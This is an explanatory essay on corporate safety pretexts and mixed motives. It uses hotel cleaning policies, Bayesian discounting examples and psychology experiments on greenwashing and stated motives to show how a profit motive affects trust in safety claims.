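# Why safety justifications lose credibility when they coincide with commercial interests

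## What counts as a safety pretext

In 1986 the environmentalist Jay Westerveld published an essay arguing that hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment were really saving on laundry. Most accounts trace the word "greenwashing" to that essay, although Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024) report in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* that they could not find the text online or establish which magazine printed it.

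A company may cite safety when it removes posts from its website to protect users, or when it holds back an AI product that criminals might misuse. Such a measure may well prevent harm, and it may also make or save the company money. When it does both, outsiders have trouble telling whether safety was the company's real reason.

A safety justification is a company's public claim that it took a measure to prevent harm. The company is claiming both that the measure prevents harm and that this is why it acted. It can be right about the measure's effect and still misreport its reasons.

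A commercial interest is a gain that the measure brings the company. It comes in four kinds:

- **Cost.** The company spends less, as with the towels.
- **Liability.** The company avoids lawsuits or fines. A hotel that removes its diving board no longer has to worry about what a guest's lawyer might say about it.
- **Publicity.** The company gains sales or reputation by looking careful.
- **Competition.** The measure hurts rivals. A hotel chain that lobbies for fire rules it already meets, and that the owners of holiday flats cannot afford, gains from those rules even if they save lives.

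A pretext is a stated reason that played no real part in the decision. Even a good reason is a pretext if nobody who made the decision cared about it. A company has mixed motives when it acts both for safety and for gain. American employment law draws a similar line. Belton explains in *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* that a court in a pretext case decides whether a lawful or an unlawful reason, but not both, motivated the employer, while a mixed-motive case allows that both did. A critic who calls a safety justification a pretext only because the company gained from it is assuming that the company had just one motive.

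### Two questions about the decision

To sort the possibilities, it helps to ask whether the company would have acted without the commercial gain, and whether it would have acted without the safety benefit.

*The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (Verstein, 2018), a survey of how American law treats people who act for more than one reason, graphs the four cases that the answers give. Each motive has a strength, and the person acts if the strengths add up to more than 1. Suppose four hotels stop changing towels daily during an epidemic, and all four tell guests the change keeps housekeepers and guests apart. The strengths in this example are invented.

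| Hotel | Safety motive | Savings motive | Acts without the savings? | Acts without the safety benefit? | What decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.2 | 0.3 | Yes | No | Safety |
| B | 0.2 | 1.3 | No | Yes | Savings |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | No | No | Both together |
| D | 1.2 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Either was enough |

Suppose four hotels stop changing guests' towels during an epidemic, and each leaves a card citing the risk of infection. Hotel A would have done this even if washing towels were free, so the savings are incidental. Hotel B would have made the cut without an epidemic to save money, and used the infection risk only as a justification. Verstein's term for both cases is "sole determination". Hotel C had considered the cut before and decided the savings weren't worth the complaints. The risk of infection alone wouldn't have persuaded it either, but the two reasons together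 did, which makes the decision "hybrid". At hotel D, either reason would have been enough on its own, so the decision is "overdetermined".

B is the most obvious candidate for a pretext, though its safety motive is 0.2 rather than zero. Somebody at B did worry about infection, but this did not change the decision. In *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, a reply to Verstein, Katz (2018) calls this "minimal causation", meaning that a factor has some causal force but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether that amounts to a "real part" in the decision is a judgement call. A charge of pretext is most clearly wrong for C. Even if a leaked memo proved that C would never have acted without the savings, safety would still have been just as necessary to the decision.

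Katz also objects that Verstein does little to justify putting numbers on motives, since a motive either is or isn't enough to act on. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the four cases, because they depend only on whether each motive is enough.

Real hotels did something similar. The Associated Press reported that some had tried cleaning rooms less often in the name of sustainability, that the practice spread much further early in the COVID-19 pandemic to promote social distancing, and that many hotels kept it as restrictions faded. Less frequent cleaning would have saved money before the pandemic too. If most hotels still cleaned daily until 2020, the savings alone were apparently not enough to make them stop, so the original cut is closer to A or C than to B.

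The pandemic brought both a safety benefit and an excuse that guests would accept. A hotel that had always wanted the savings but feared complaints could now take them. Whether it would have done so without the safety benefit may depend on whether it would still have had the excuse.

Keeping the cut was a separate decision with its own motives. CBS News' *Make your own darn bed* quotes Hilton's chief executive, Christopher Nassetta, who told investors in February 2021 that work on its brands was about "making them higher-margin businesses and creating more labor efficiencies", and that they would need less labour after the crisis than before it. This is good evidence that savings shaped the long-term plan, but weaker evidence about motives in the spring of 2020. A chief executive talking to investors will also emphasise margins whatever other motives the company has.

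AHLA's *Hotel Room Cleaning Practices Reflect Guest Preferences* (2022), a one-page brief from the American Hotel and Lodging Association, sets out the industry's defence. It cites pandemic-era guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, against daily cleaning of occupied rooms unless the guest asked for it. It also cites a poll of 2,210 adults in which nearly seven in ten did not want daily cleaning at their next stay, though that figure seems to include the 12% who had no preference. Guest preference is a further reason for the cut, and a model that considers only safety and commercial interest leaves it out. In autumn 2023, Hilton began bringing back automatic daily cleaning at its luxury and full-service brands. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that hotels were reintroducing the service "as travel has rebounded", which sounds as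 if the policy followed demand more than infection.

### When either reason would have been enough

Hotel D is the hardest of the four to classify, because its critics are right that it would have cut the towels for the money alone, and its managers are also right that they would have done it just for safety.

Under the usual test of causation, which lawyers call the "but for" test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Katz points out that when one motive is sufficient by itself, the other cannot pass this test. At hotel D each motive is sufficient, so by this test neither caused the decision, even though both were good reasons for it.

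The two questions also cannot show whether both reasons were at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the problem with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back, but would have fired otherwise. Only one of them killed the dictator, who would still have died if either one had stayed home.

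Hotel D could be like that. Suppose the finance director ordered the towel cut in March, and it was already in force when the safety committee, which would have ordered the same cut, met in April. Safety then played no part in the decision, so the safety reason on the bathroom card is a pretext, even though the hotel would have made the cut for safety alone.

The philosopher David Lewis distinguished the two assassins by tracing the chain of events between each of them and the death. A bullet in flight connects one of them to the death, and nothing connects the other. A company's nearest equivalent to the bullet is its minutes, drafts and dates. These records will help if the finance team acted in March and the safety team in April, but not much if the directors discussed both reasons at one meeting and agreed. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about cases in which a complete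 chain of events connects each of two causes to the effect.

*Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* (Isserow, 2022) reviews a debate among moral philosophers over the same problem of coinciding motives. Henson held that an act done from both duty and sympathy can have moral worth, provided duty alone would have been enough to motivate it. Herman replied that this leaves good conduct too much to luck, because the same two motives may conflict on another occasion and the person may then do wrong.

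Herman's worry also applies to hotel D, because the two questions cover what the hotel would do without the gain but not what it would do at a loss. D's safety motive has a strength of 1.2, so D would act even if the measure saved it nothing. Suppose instead that the safe course costs money, and that this counts against acting with a strength of 0.5. The total falls to 0.7 and the hotel does nothing. So a company can truthfully claim that it would have acted for safety alone and still drop safety once it becomes expensive. The 0.7 is probably more relevant than the 1.2 to how far anyone should trust the hotel next year.

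Herman held that a motive can be present without operating, which another philosopher, Beck, had found close to contradictory. The idea is puzzling when applied to a single mind but quite ordinary in a company, where the person who wants the savings may not be the one who signs the order. This division also makes it harder to say what "the company's" motive was, and Verstein remarks that the complications "grow geometrically" when the actor is an organisation.

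### Three claims that critics run together

A critic of a safety justification may be claiming that the measure does not protect anyone, that safety was not the real reason for it, or that it goes further than safety requires. Annoyed customers tend to make all three claims at once, but any of them can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. Testing the measure can show whether it protects people, examining how the decision was made can reveal the reason, and comparing the measure with the size of the hazard can show whether it goes too far.

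A safety measure can fail to protect anyone and still have a sincere reason behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His example in *Beyond Security Theater* is the photo ID check in office buildings. Similarly, a hotel might tell housekeepers to knock and wait ten seconds before they enter a room, in the honest belief that this reduces infection. The rule would protect nobody, but the reason would be sincere and the rule would not be excessive; if anything, the danger would call for more. Schneier argues in *In Praise of Security Theater* that security theater can be useful when it brings people's feeling of security closer to the facts, but he adds that politicians and corporations usually use it to avoid the hard work of real security.

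Hotel B is an example of a false reason with no other fault. It cut back on towels for the money, but if the cut followed the public health guidance of the time and went no further, then by the best official advice it protected people and was proportionate.

A safety measure can be excessive even if it is effective and sincere. For example, a hotel afraid of infection might leave every room empty for a week between guests when one day would be enough. The policy protects people, and the lost bookings suggest that the fear is real.

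Hotel cleaning during the pandemic is a less clear case. In April 2021 the CDC eased its advice on cleaning surfaces, but the large hotel chains mostly kept their pandemic cleaning programmes. Skift (2021), a travel industry news site, reported that operators would not pull back until the outlook for demand was more stable, and that Hyatt would keep its programme after the pandemic. If the timing depended on bookings, the cleaning was partly advertising, and the chains continued it for publicity after the official advice had softened. Continuing the extra cleaning does not by itself prove this, since a company that was merely cautious would also have taken some weeks to review the new advice, as the hotel group IHG told Skift it was doing.

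### Hypocrisy and exaggeration

Hypocrisy is a mismatch between what a company professes and what it does elsewhere. The towel story also involves some hypocrisy. According to The Sustainable Agency's blog, which is not a strong source, Westerveld saw the towel card in 1983 at a resort in Fiji that was clearing land for an expansion. The resort was hypocritical about nature, but the expansion doesn't show why it printed the card, which may have been the idea of a manager who hated waste.

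In *Playing Dirty*, the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE accuses hotels of hypocrisy for promising enhanced cleaning during the pandemic while some moved to end daily room cleaning permanently. It also says those hotels wanted to cut labour costs by ending it, which amounts to a charge of pretext against any hotel that gave safety as the reason. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, so its quotations are worth checking. The one from Nassetta matches the remark CBS News reported.

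A company can also state a pretext without being a hypocrite. Herman describes duty as a "limiting condition", which rules out wrong actions and leaves the choice among the rest to other motives. Many companies may treat safety this way, choosing measures for profit and rejecting any that would endanger people. Such a company does care about safety, but if it tells guests that it cut towel service for safety, it is still stating a pretext, because it chose that measure for profit.

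A safety claim is exaggerated if it overstates the danger, whatever the company's motive. Schneier writes of "movie-plot threats", overly specific attack scenarios that frighten people more than data does, and executives are as susceptible to them as anyone else. A company may therefore overstate a real danger because its managers sincerely believe the frightening story. It may also describe a danger accurately but act for the money.

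The word "greenwashing" is now used for most of these cases. Løhre and colleagues quote an encyclopedia definition: falsely promoting an organisation's environmental efforts, or spending more on promoting them than on the efforts themselves. Neither part of the definition concerns the organisation's motive. A hotel that truthfully reports how much water its towel cards save, but prints them only to cut the laundry bill, would not meet that definition, even though it does what Westerveld complained about. Because the word is used so loosely, participants in experiments who are asked to rate a company's "greenwashing" may have any of these faults in mind.

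## Why a profit motive makes a safety reason harder to believe

A guest at one of the four hotels sees yesterday's towels on the rail and a card about infection. The guest can guess that the hotel is saving money on laundry, but cannot see how strong the hotel's motives were. How much should that guess weaken the guest's belief in what the card says?

The social psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle holds that, when people explain an event, the role of a given cause "is discounted if other causes are also present" (*The processes of causal attribution*, 1973, quoted in Pirok's *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, 1983). Rosenfield and Stephan, in *When discounting fails* (1977), trace the principle to a 1971 paper and explain that Kelley applied it to events with "multiple sufficient causes", each of which could have produced the event alone.

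*When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, a review by Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), gives the example of someone who buys a sprinkler system and finds the lawn wet the next morning. The sprinklers seem to have worked. Then the newspaper reports overnight rain, and the owner becomes less sure, because rain alone would explain the wet grass even though it doesn't stop sprinklers from working.

Kelley's sentence is about the role a cause plays, not whether it is present. Most later theories ignore this difference, as Khemlani and Oppenheimer point out. The difference matters for pretexts because a company can care about safety and still have made a particular decision for the money, as hotel D did when its finance director acted first. It is easier to estimate the probability that the company cares about safety. That probability is also an upper limit on the probability that concern for safety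 played a part in the decision, since it couldn't have if the company had none.

### When discounting is rational

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Under this rule, the probability that a company cares about safety, given that it acted, equals the probability that it both cares and acts, divided by the probability that it acts.

Suppose a company takes a safety measure if it cares about safety or if it stands to profit, and either reason is enough. The probability that it cares is 0.4. The probability that it stands to profit is 0.5, whether or not it cares. Out of 100 such companies:

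| | Stands to profit | Does not stand to profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cares about safety | 20 act | 20 act |
| Does not care | 30 act | 30 do nothing |

Before the company does anything, an observer should put the chance that it cares at 40%. Seventy of the 100 companies act, and 40 of those care, so seeing the company act raises the chance to 40/70, or about 57%. If the observer then learns that the company profits, only the left-hand column matters. All 50 companies in it act and 20 of them care, so the chance falls back to 40%. If the observer learns instead that the company does not profit, the chance rises to 100%, because in this example nothing else could have made it act.

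The fall from 57% to 40% only cancels the rise that the measure had produced. A company that profits from the measure would have taken it with or without concern for safety, so the measure is no longer evidence for or against that concern. An observer who knew about the profit from the start would have stayed at 40%.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting point "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting", though they note that researchers often use the terms interchangeably. They also report that the psychologists Morris and Larrick found four factors that determine how much discounting is rational: how likely each cause was beforehand, whether it is sufficient for the effect, whether the causes are independent, and how many there are.

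It matters a great deal whether the profit alone would be enough to make a company act. Suppose the profit is so small that it would persuade only one in three of the companies that don't care. Of the companies that stand to profit, 20 that care and 10 that don't now act, so the chance that a company cares, given that it acts and is known to profit, is two thirds instead of 40%. If every company were like hotel C, which needed both reasons, only companies that cared would act, and learning about the savings would not weaken the evidence that they cared.

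The 100% in the example is too high because companies can have more than two reasons to act. Hotels, for instance, also said that guests didn't want daily cleaning. If guests' wishes would lead one in five companies to act regardless of their other motives, then 6 of the 30 companies with neither concern nor profit would also act. A company that acts and is known to gain nothing would then have a 20 in 26 chance of caring, or about 77%.

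Direct information about a motive can make people less likely to discount it when they learn of another possible cause. Rosenfield and Stephan told students about a man's temperament and his group's attitude to hostility, then showed them a video of him insulting another member. The group's attitude did not reliably affect how much the students blamed his aggressive nature, apparently because they had already judged it. A second study, in which each student learned about only one of the two causes, suggested that people may discount only causes they know nothing about beforehand. Something similar may be reasonable with companies. Someone who has read the safety committee's minutes has less need to infer the company's concern for safety from the measure itself, so learning that the measure is profitable should change that person's mind less.

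### How belief can fall below its starting point

So far we have considered only the company's actions. Any safety justification it gives for them is further evidence, and can count against the company.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety, and that insincere companies announce a safety reason with probability 0.8 and sincere ones with probability 0.5. This could happen if a hotel that cuts a service to save money needs a reason to give its guests, while a hotel that is worried about its diving board may remove it without explanation. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 80 insincere ones and 50 sincere ones make the announcement. The chance that an announcing company is sincere is therefore 50/130, or about 38%, down from 50%.

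The result depends on the two announcement rates, which are invented here. If they were equal, the announcement would be cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true, and belief would stay at 50%. If they were swapped, belief would rise to about 62%. The real rates are hard to measure because measuring them requires knowing the motives of companies that gave no reason, so a critic who treats every safety announcement as a bad sign is guessing at them.

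With the original rates, a company that keeps quiet seems more likely to be sincere than one that explains itself, since 50 of the 70 silent companies are sincere. This advantage would be unlikely to last once companies noticed it, because insincere ones would learn to keep quiet too.

The two effects can add up. In the earlier example, 20 caring companies and 30 others remained after news of the profit. If half of the caring companies and 80% of the others cite safety, that gives 10 caring companies and 24 others. The chance that a company cares therefore drops from 40% to about 29% once it cites safety.

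An exposed pretext lowers observers' estimate of the chance that a company cares about safety even before it takes a new measure. Suppose journalists or courts have caught 4 in 10 of the companies that don't care giving a pretext, and 1 in 10 of those that do. (A company can care and still have a department that once lied.) Among the original 100 companies, that is 24 that don't care and 4 that do, so the chance that a company with such a record cares is 4 in 28, or about 14%. A new measure raises this only to 25%, and news that the company profits from the measure brings it back to 14%.

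This is a fair inference as long as the record still describes the company. It is weaker if the managers responsible have left. It is also weaker if reporters watch the company closely, because they will find more there than at an equally dishonest company that nobody investigates.

When one company's safety reason is exposed as a pretext, people may also see other companies differently. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines "propensity to trust" as a person's general willingness to trust others before knowing anything about them, which works much like a starting probability. But because the paper treats this propensity as a stable trait, one scandal would probably change people's beliefs about an industry more than their propensity to trust.

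### The sceptic's argument

People who doubt a safety justification often reason roughly like this:

1. The company gains from the measure.
2. So it would have taken the measure anyway.
3. So the measure shows no concern for safety.
4. So the company has no concern for safety.
5. So the measure is useless.

It is usually easy to show that a company gained from a safety measure, but the gain may have been too small to make the company act without the safety reason. The savings from less cleaning, for example, were apparently too small for most hotels before 2020. A sceptic who claims that the company would have acted anyway has to show that the gain was enough by itself, for instance by finding similar companies that took the measure when there was no safety reason for it.

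A company that gains from an action might have taken it without the gain. *Doing Good For Maybe Nothing* (Silver and Silverman, 2021) suggests that observers may ask what the actor would have done without the reward. The paper uses this question to explain why a company that goes green with an uncertain prospect of profit seems more committed than one that is sure of a smaller profit. Taking that chance suggests that the company might have acted for no reward at all.

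If the company really would have acted anyway, the sceptic is right that the mere fact that it acted is no evidence of concern, and the figure returns to 40%. But the way it acted may still be informative. A hotel that wanted only the savings would have no reason to leave rooms empty between guests, so if a hotel did that as well, the empty rooms would be evidence of concern.

The argument goes wrong again when it moves from "shows no concern" to "has no concern". In the example, 20 of the 50 companies that profit do care, but an observer can't tell from the measure which 20. A sceptic who already believed that one hotel in ten cares can still believe it after hearing about the laundry bill, but the bill is not evidence for that belief.

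It is easy to mistake mixed motives for a purely commercial one. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* reports experiments in which people judged explanations with fewer causes more likely to be true, and needed disproportionate evidence before they preferred a more complex one. "They did it for the money" gives one cause, while mixed motives involve at least two. People sometimes make the opposite error, rating two reasons together as more likely than one of them alone, although the combination can't be more likely. Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon (1994) discuss this error in *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction*.

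How the other cause is described also matters. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) found that people doubted one cause when told that a second had definitely influenced the event, but not when the second was only mentioned as a possibility. Pirok found that college students distinguish between general claims, such as "rain makes lawns wet", and specific ones, such as "rain made this lawn wet". People usually take a specific claim to exclude other causes. So a reader who learns that a hotel "cut towel service to save money" may conclude that safety had nothing to do with it, even if the writer meant that savings were only one reason.

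The last step, which infers that a measure is useless because the company isn't concerned about safety, fails because a cut made for the money can still protect people, as hotel B's could. Motive does have some bearing on effect, since a company that doesn't care about safety has less reason to check that its measure works. How much this matters depends on what the company gains. A hotel that removes its diving board to avoid lawsuits gets what it wants only if guests stop hurting themselves, so it has a commercial reason to choose a measure that works. A hotel that wants publicity needs a measure that guests notice, which may not be one that protects them.

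### When a company makes safety pay

The example assumed that companies that care about safety are as likely to profit from a measure as companies that don't. But companies have some control over which measures are profitable. A hotel owner who worries about fire might negotiate an insurance premium that falls when the hotel installs sprinklers, or advertise to families who will pay extra for a safe building. A critic who later discovers the lower premium has found a real commercial interest, but it exists because the owner worried about fire.

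A finance department might also start by looking for services to cut and then choose the ones for which it can give a respectable safety reason. Companies that don't care about safety would then be more likely to profit from their safety measures than companies that do.

In each row of this table, 40 of 100 companies care and 50 stand to profit, as before. The rows differ only in how many companies do both.

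| Who stands to profit | Caring companies that profit | Other companies that profit | Chance of caring after the company acts | Chance of caring after news of the profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds equally | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 57% | 40% |
| Mostly companies that care | 30 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 67% | 60% |
| Mostly companies that don't | 10 of 40 | 40 of 60 | 50% | 20% |

Learning of the profit lowers belief in every row, so some discounting is always justified, but the final level of belief varies a great deal. If caring companies tend to find profitable safety measures, a company that profits is more likely to care than one picked at random, and the observer should finish at 60%, above the original 40%. If uncaring companies tend to look for profitable measures that they can justify on safety grounds, the observer should finish at 20%. In that case the profit is evidence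 against concern, which gives the sceptic a better argument than the claim that the company would have acted anyway.

An outsider who knows only that the company profits can't tell which row applies. The history of the arrangement may help. A hotel that paid for sprinklers years before any insurer offered a discount looks more credible than one that first mentioned the fire risk in the month the discount became available. The early sprinklers are a costly signal, an expense that a sincere company can justify more easily than an insincere one.

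A commercial interest can also create a concern for safety. A hotel whose insurance premium depends on its fire record may hire a fire officer, who will probably care about preventing fires whatever the premium is. After a few years, a hotel that started out trying to save money may also care about safety.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

People who doubt a company's motives may still find it credible in other respects. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is a party's skills in a particular field. Benevolence is how much people believe the party wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the perception that the party keeps to principles they find acceptable, and it depends partly on whether its actions match its words. The model describes one person's trust in another within an organisation, so it fits a company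 and its customers only loosely.

Suspicion of a profit motive mostly affects judgments of benevolence, which the definition separates from profit. A guest who took the towel card as evidence that the hotel cared about guests' health loses that evidence after learning about the savings. As in the 40% example, the guest may simply return to the opinion of the hotel's benevolence they held before seeing the card.

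The hotel's perceived integrity suffers if the guest also concludes that the card was untrue. A hotel that wrote "we have stopped changing towels daily to keep our prices down" would show no sign of benevolence, but its words would match its actions. A hotel that stops for the same reason but cites infection has misled its guests, and they may wonder what else it has misled them about. Even the opportunity to gain from a lie can reduce trust. According to Mayer and colleagues, trustworthiness in the persuasion studies that Kelley helped run at Yale in the early 1950s depended on whether a speaker had a motive to lie.

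Among the general public, doubts about a company's integrity probably do more damage than doubts about its benevolence. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as they get to know each other. Most customers never get to know a company that way, so they judge it largely on whether it has told the truth before. Being caught using safety as a pretext can therefore hurt a company more than being found to profit from a safety decision.

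A profit motive hardly affects a company's ability. A hotel can know a lot about infection and still cite it for selfish reasons. A sceptic who calls a measure useless because the company only wanted the money is using doubts about benevolence to answer a question that is mostly about ability.

People can also rely on a company without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues define trust as accepting vulnerability to another party whether or not one can monitor it. They distinguish it from cooperation, which doesn't require trust when the other party's own motives clearly lead it to do what one wants. A guest who thinks a hotel cares only about its insurance premium can still expect the sprinklers to work, at least while the insurer offers a discount for them.

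## Experiments on how people judge the motives companies state

A hotel that stops changing towels both to prevent infection and to save money can tell guests either reason or both. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice, mostly with environmental measures and invented companies. Because an invented company has no real motives, these experiments can show what makes people more or less suspicious, but not whether they judge motives correctly.

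### Admitting to a profit motive

*Sustainability or Profitability?* (de Vries, Terwel and colleagues, 2015) reports the influential finding, repeated in three experiments, that people suspect a company of more greenwashing when it cites the environment as its reason for a green investment than when it cites profit. Participants read about a fictitious oil company that was investing in carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and stores it underground. The company gave one of the two reasons, and participants rated how far it was greenwashing.

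| Experiment | People | Environmental motive | Profit motive | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Vries and colleagues, first | 57 | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| Second | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
| Third | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Replication of the second | 176 | 4.30 | 4.41 | -0.09 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By this measure, the first three effects are very large. Another group in the first experiment read no motive, and they also suspected more greenwashing than the profit group. This suggests that admitting a profit motive lowered suspicion, more than it suggests that the environmental claim raised it. People who read the environmental motive were more inclined to think the company was investing for its image.

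The samples were small, with roughly 20 to 27 people in each group. Another problem is that one of the three questions in the second experiment was whether the company wanted to improve its reputation by presenting itself as environmentally friendly. A company that says it is after profit is hardly presenting itself that way, so it could score low on this question even among people who thought it dishonest.

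The last row of the table comes from Løhre and colleagues, who repeated the second experiment in Norway with somewhat reworded questions. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. About a third of the 516 participants read the two versions that matched the original. The others read about a company that gave both motives, or about a construction company developing carbon-negative concrete.

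The difference all but vanished. The replication's 95% confidence interval for d runs from -0.38 to 0.21 and the original's from 0.37 to 1.59, so the two don't even overlap. Almost half of the Norwegian participants could not correctly pick out which motive the company had given, which would blur any real difference, but the results were much the same without them. (Hotel guests may not read towel cards very closely either.)

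Context could explain some of the gap. The Dutch experiment took place in 2010, during a public dispute over a planned storage site at Barendrecht, while carbon capture was less controversial in Norway by 2023. But the original result could also have been due to chance, given the small samples.

Løhre and colleagues also asked how much people liked the company. On a 7-point scale, companies that cited the environment scored 0.53 higher than those that cited profit, and companies that cited both scored 0.40 higher. This finding was exploratory, but it runs against the advice that companies should admit to a profit motive. In Norway, admitting it did not measurably reduce suspicion, and citing only profit made people like the company less. Companies that gave both reasons were not measurably less liked than those that cited only the environment. If this holds up, a company with mixed motives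 can describe them accurately without losing goodwill.

Other evidence supports the original advice, although much of it comes from the same research group. In *Origins and consequences of public trust*, Terwel (2009) argues that most people cannot judge carbon capture on its merits, so they rely on their trust in the organisations promoting it. People like to hear that an industrial company cares about the environment, but they may also think it is hiding its real reason. The experiments that Terwel and colleagues published in 2009 seem to support this. In *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester report that people reacted badly to a company that cited only the environment as its motive for carbon capture. They reacted less badly when the company also acknowledged a financial motive, and citing money alone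 worked about as well as citing both.

Van Prooijen's earlier *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power* (2019) reports a different result for wind power. In its three experiments, energy suppliers seemed more sincere and trustworthy when they expressed concern for the environment, and acknowledging a financial motive made no difference.

Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that the technology matters because it determines whether people look for hidden motives. Carbon capture was unfamiliar and worrying, while wind power was popular. They cite a marketing experiment by Forehand and Grier in which a company's admission that it stood to gain helped only when participants had first been asked to think about the company's motives. Other participants preferred a company that mentioned only the public benefit.

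This is plausible, but nobody tested it in the energy experiments. If it is right, admitting a commercial motive helps a company most when people already suspect one. If a hotel's guests had never thought about its laundry bill, the admission would only draw their attention to it.

### Acting because the law requires it

A hotel that removes its diving board for fear of lawsuits could also give that as its reason. The closest experiments to this case are about companies that act because a regulation requires them to.

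Van Prooijen and colleagues recruited 117 people in the Netherlands, partly through social media, and showed them a web page from an invented oil company that was cutting its own greenhouse gas emissions. Every version of the page expressed concern for the environment. Some versions added that the changes would lower production costs, some added that emissions rules were getting stricter, some included both statements, and some included neither. Participants then rated three possible motives on 7-point scales.

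| Motive people saw in the company | Costs not mentioned | Costs mentioned | Law not mentioned | Law mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere concern | 3.89 | 3.53 | 4.01 | 3.51 |
| Ordinary business goals | 5.31 | 5.56 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Exploiting environmental problems | 4.08 | 4.63 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Both admissions made the environmental concern look less sincere, as discounting predicts, because each offers another explanation for the same measure. But only the financial admission made the company look more self-serving. Perceived sincerity fell slightly more with the legal admission than with the financial one (0.50 versus 0.36), which would make sense if people thought a legal requirement was enough to make the company act. With about 29 people per version, though, this difference is too small to support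 a conclusion.

Participants' general distrust of oil companies, measured before they saw the page, was more strongly related to their ratings than any motive the page stated. By a standard measure of effect size, distrust accounted for 16% of the remaining variation in the sincerity ratings and 24% in the exploitation ratings, while no stated motive accounted for more than 8%. Participants also tended to infer a profit motive themselves. Those whose page mentioned no economic motives still gave an average answer of 4.20 out of 7 when asked whether the company had communicated any.

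It's unclear whether people would judge fear of liability more like the legal motive or the financial one. A company has little choice about obeying an emissions rule, but a hotel that removes a diving board to avoid being sued has chosen to protect its own money, and guests might see that as an ordinary business decision. The experiment also didn't include a company that cited the law without claiming to care about the environment.

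De Jong, Huluba and Beldad (2020), in *Different Shades of Greenwashing*, tested what happens when a newspaper reveals a company's legal reason, rather than the company volunteering it as the oil company did. They based their scenario on a complaint about the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which had cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the system on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones sailing in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

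In the experiment, 160 people rated an invented cruise company after reading its website and again after reading a news article about it. Depending on the version, the article reported that the company's green measures were real, partly real or non-existent. Half of the versions also said that the law required those measures.

If the company had lied about the measures, its rating for environmental performance fell steeply, and whether the law required them made no reliable difference. Half-lies did as much damage as complete lies, and people also thought worse of the cruises. The motive mattered only if the measures were real, in which case ratings rose when the company had acted on its own initiative and fell when it had taken credit for obeying the law.

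Hotel B, which cut towels to save money in a way that may well have protected people, is the closest match to a company that takes real measures but misreports its reasons. The result suggests that people hold a false reason against a company even when the measure is genuine, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much. The article about the company acting on its own initiative also announced its nomination for an environmental award, while the other article accused it of passing off legal duties as its own idea. Some of the difference could therefore come from praise and criticism in general. The experiment also had little power to detect an overall effect of motive, so finding none across all six versions is only weak evidence that motive has no effect.

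### When profit taints a good deed

A company can lose credit for a good deed even if it hasn't hidden that it profits from it. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, tested four descriptions of the clothing company Gap on 206 people. Three of them described a real campaign in which Gap pledged half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria, and these three differed by only a sentence or two. The ratings below are on 9-point scales.

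| What people read about Gap | Liking | Morality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the campaign | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| The donation | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| The donation, and that Gap kept the other half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| The same, and that Gap need not have donated at all | 5.83 | 6.91 |

Mentioning the profit took away nearly all the moral credit that Gap had earned from its campaign. Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic, news of a profit returned the observer to the starting point of 40%. But people also liked Gap less than they would have with no campaign, so on that measure the company would have done better not to mention the campaign.

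Newman and Cain's explanation is that people compare a donation that also earns money with a purer one that doesn't, but make no such comparison for an ordinary selfish act. In another of their experiments, a business owner who wanted more customers either gave millions to charity or spent the millions on advertising. People rated the donor slightly lower, at 5.70 against 6.34 for the advertiser. When reminded of what the owner could have done instead, they rated the donor higher, at 6.53 against 5.49.

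People who agree on all the facts about a towel card may still disagree about how much credit the hotel deserves, because they too are making different comparisons. A critic may compare the hotel with one that protects its guests at its own expense, while the manager compares it with one that does nothing about infection.

A profit motive can also affect what people choose. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to pick an event promoter, either for a charity or for a corporation raising money from investors. One promoter raised more but took a percentage. People choosing for the charity gave up about $173,000 on average before they would hire this promoter, compared with about $59,000 for people choosing for the corporation. By analogy, people might turn down a safety measure that would protect them because they resent that the company benefits too.

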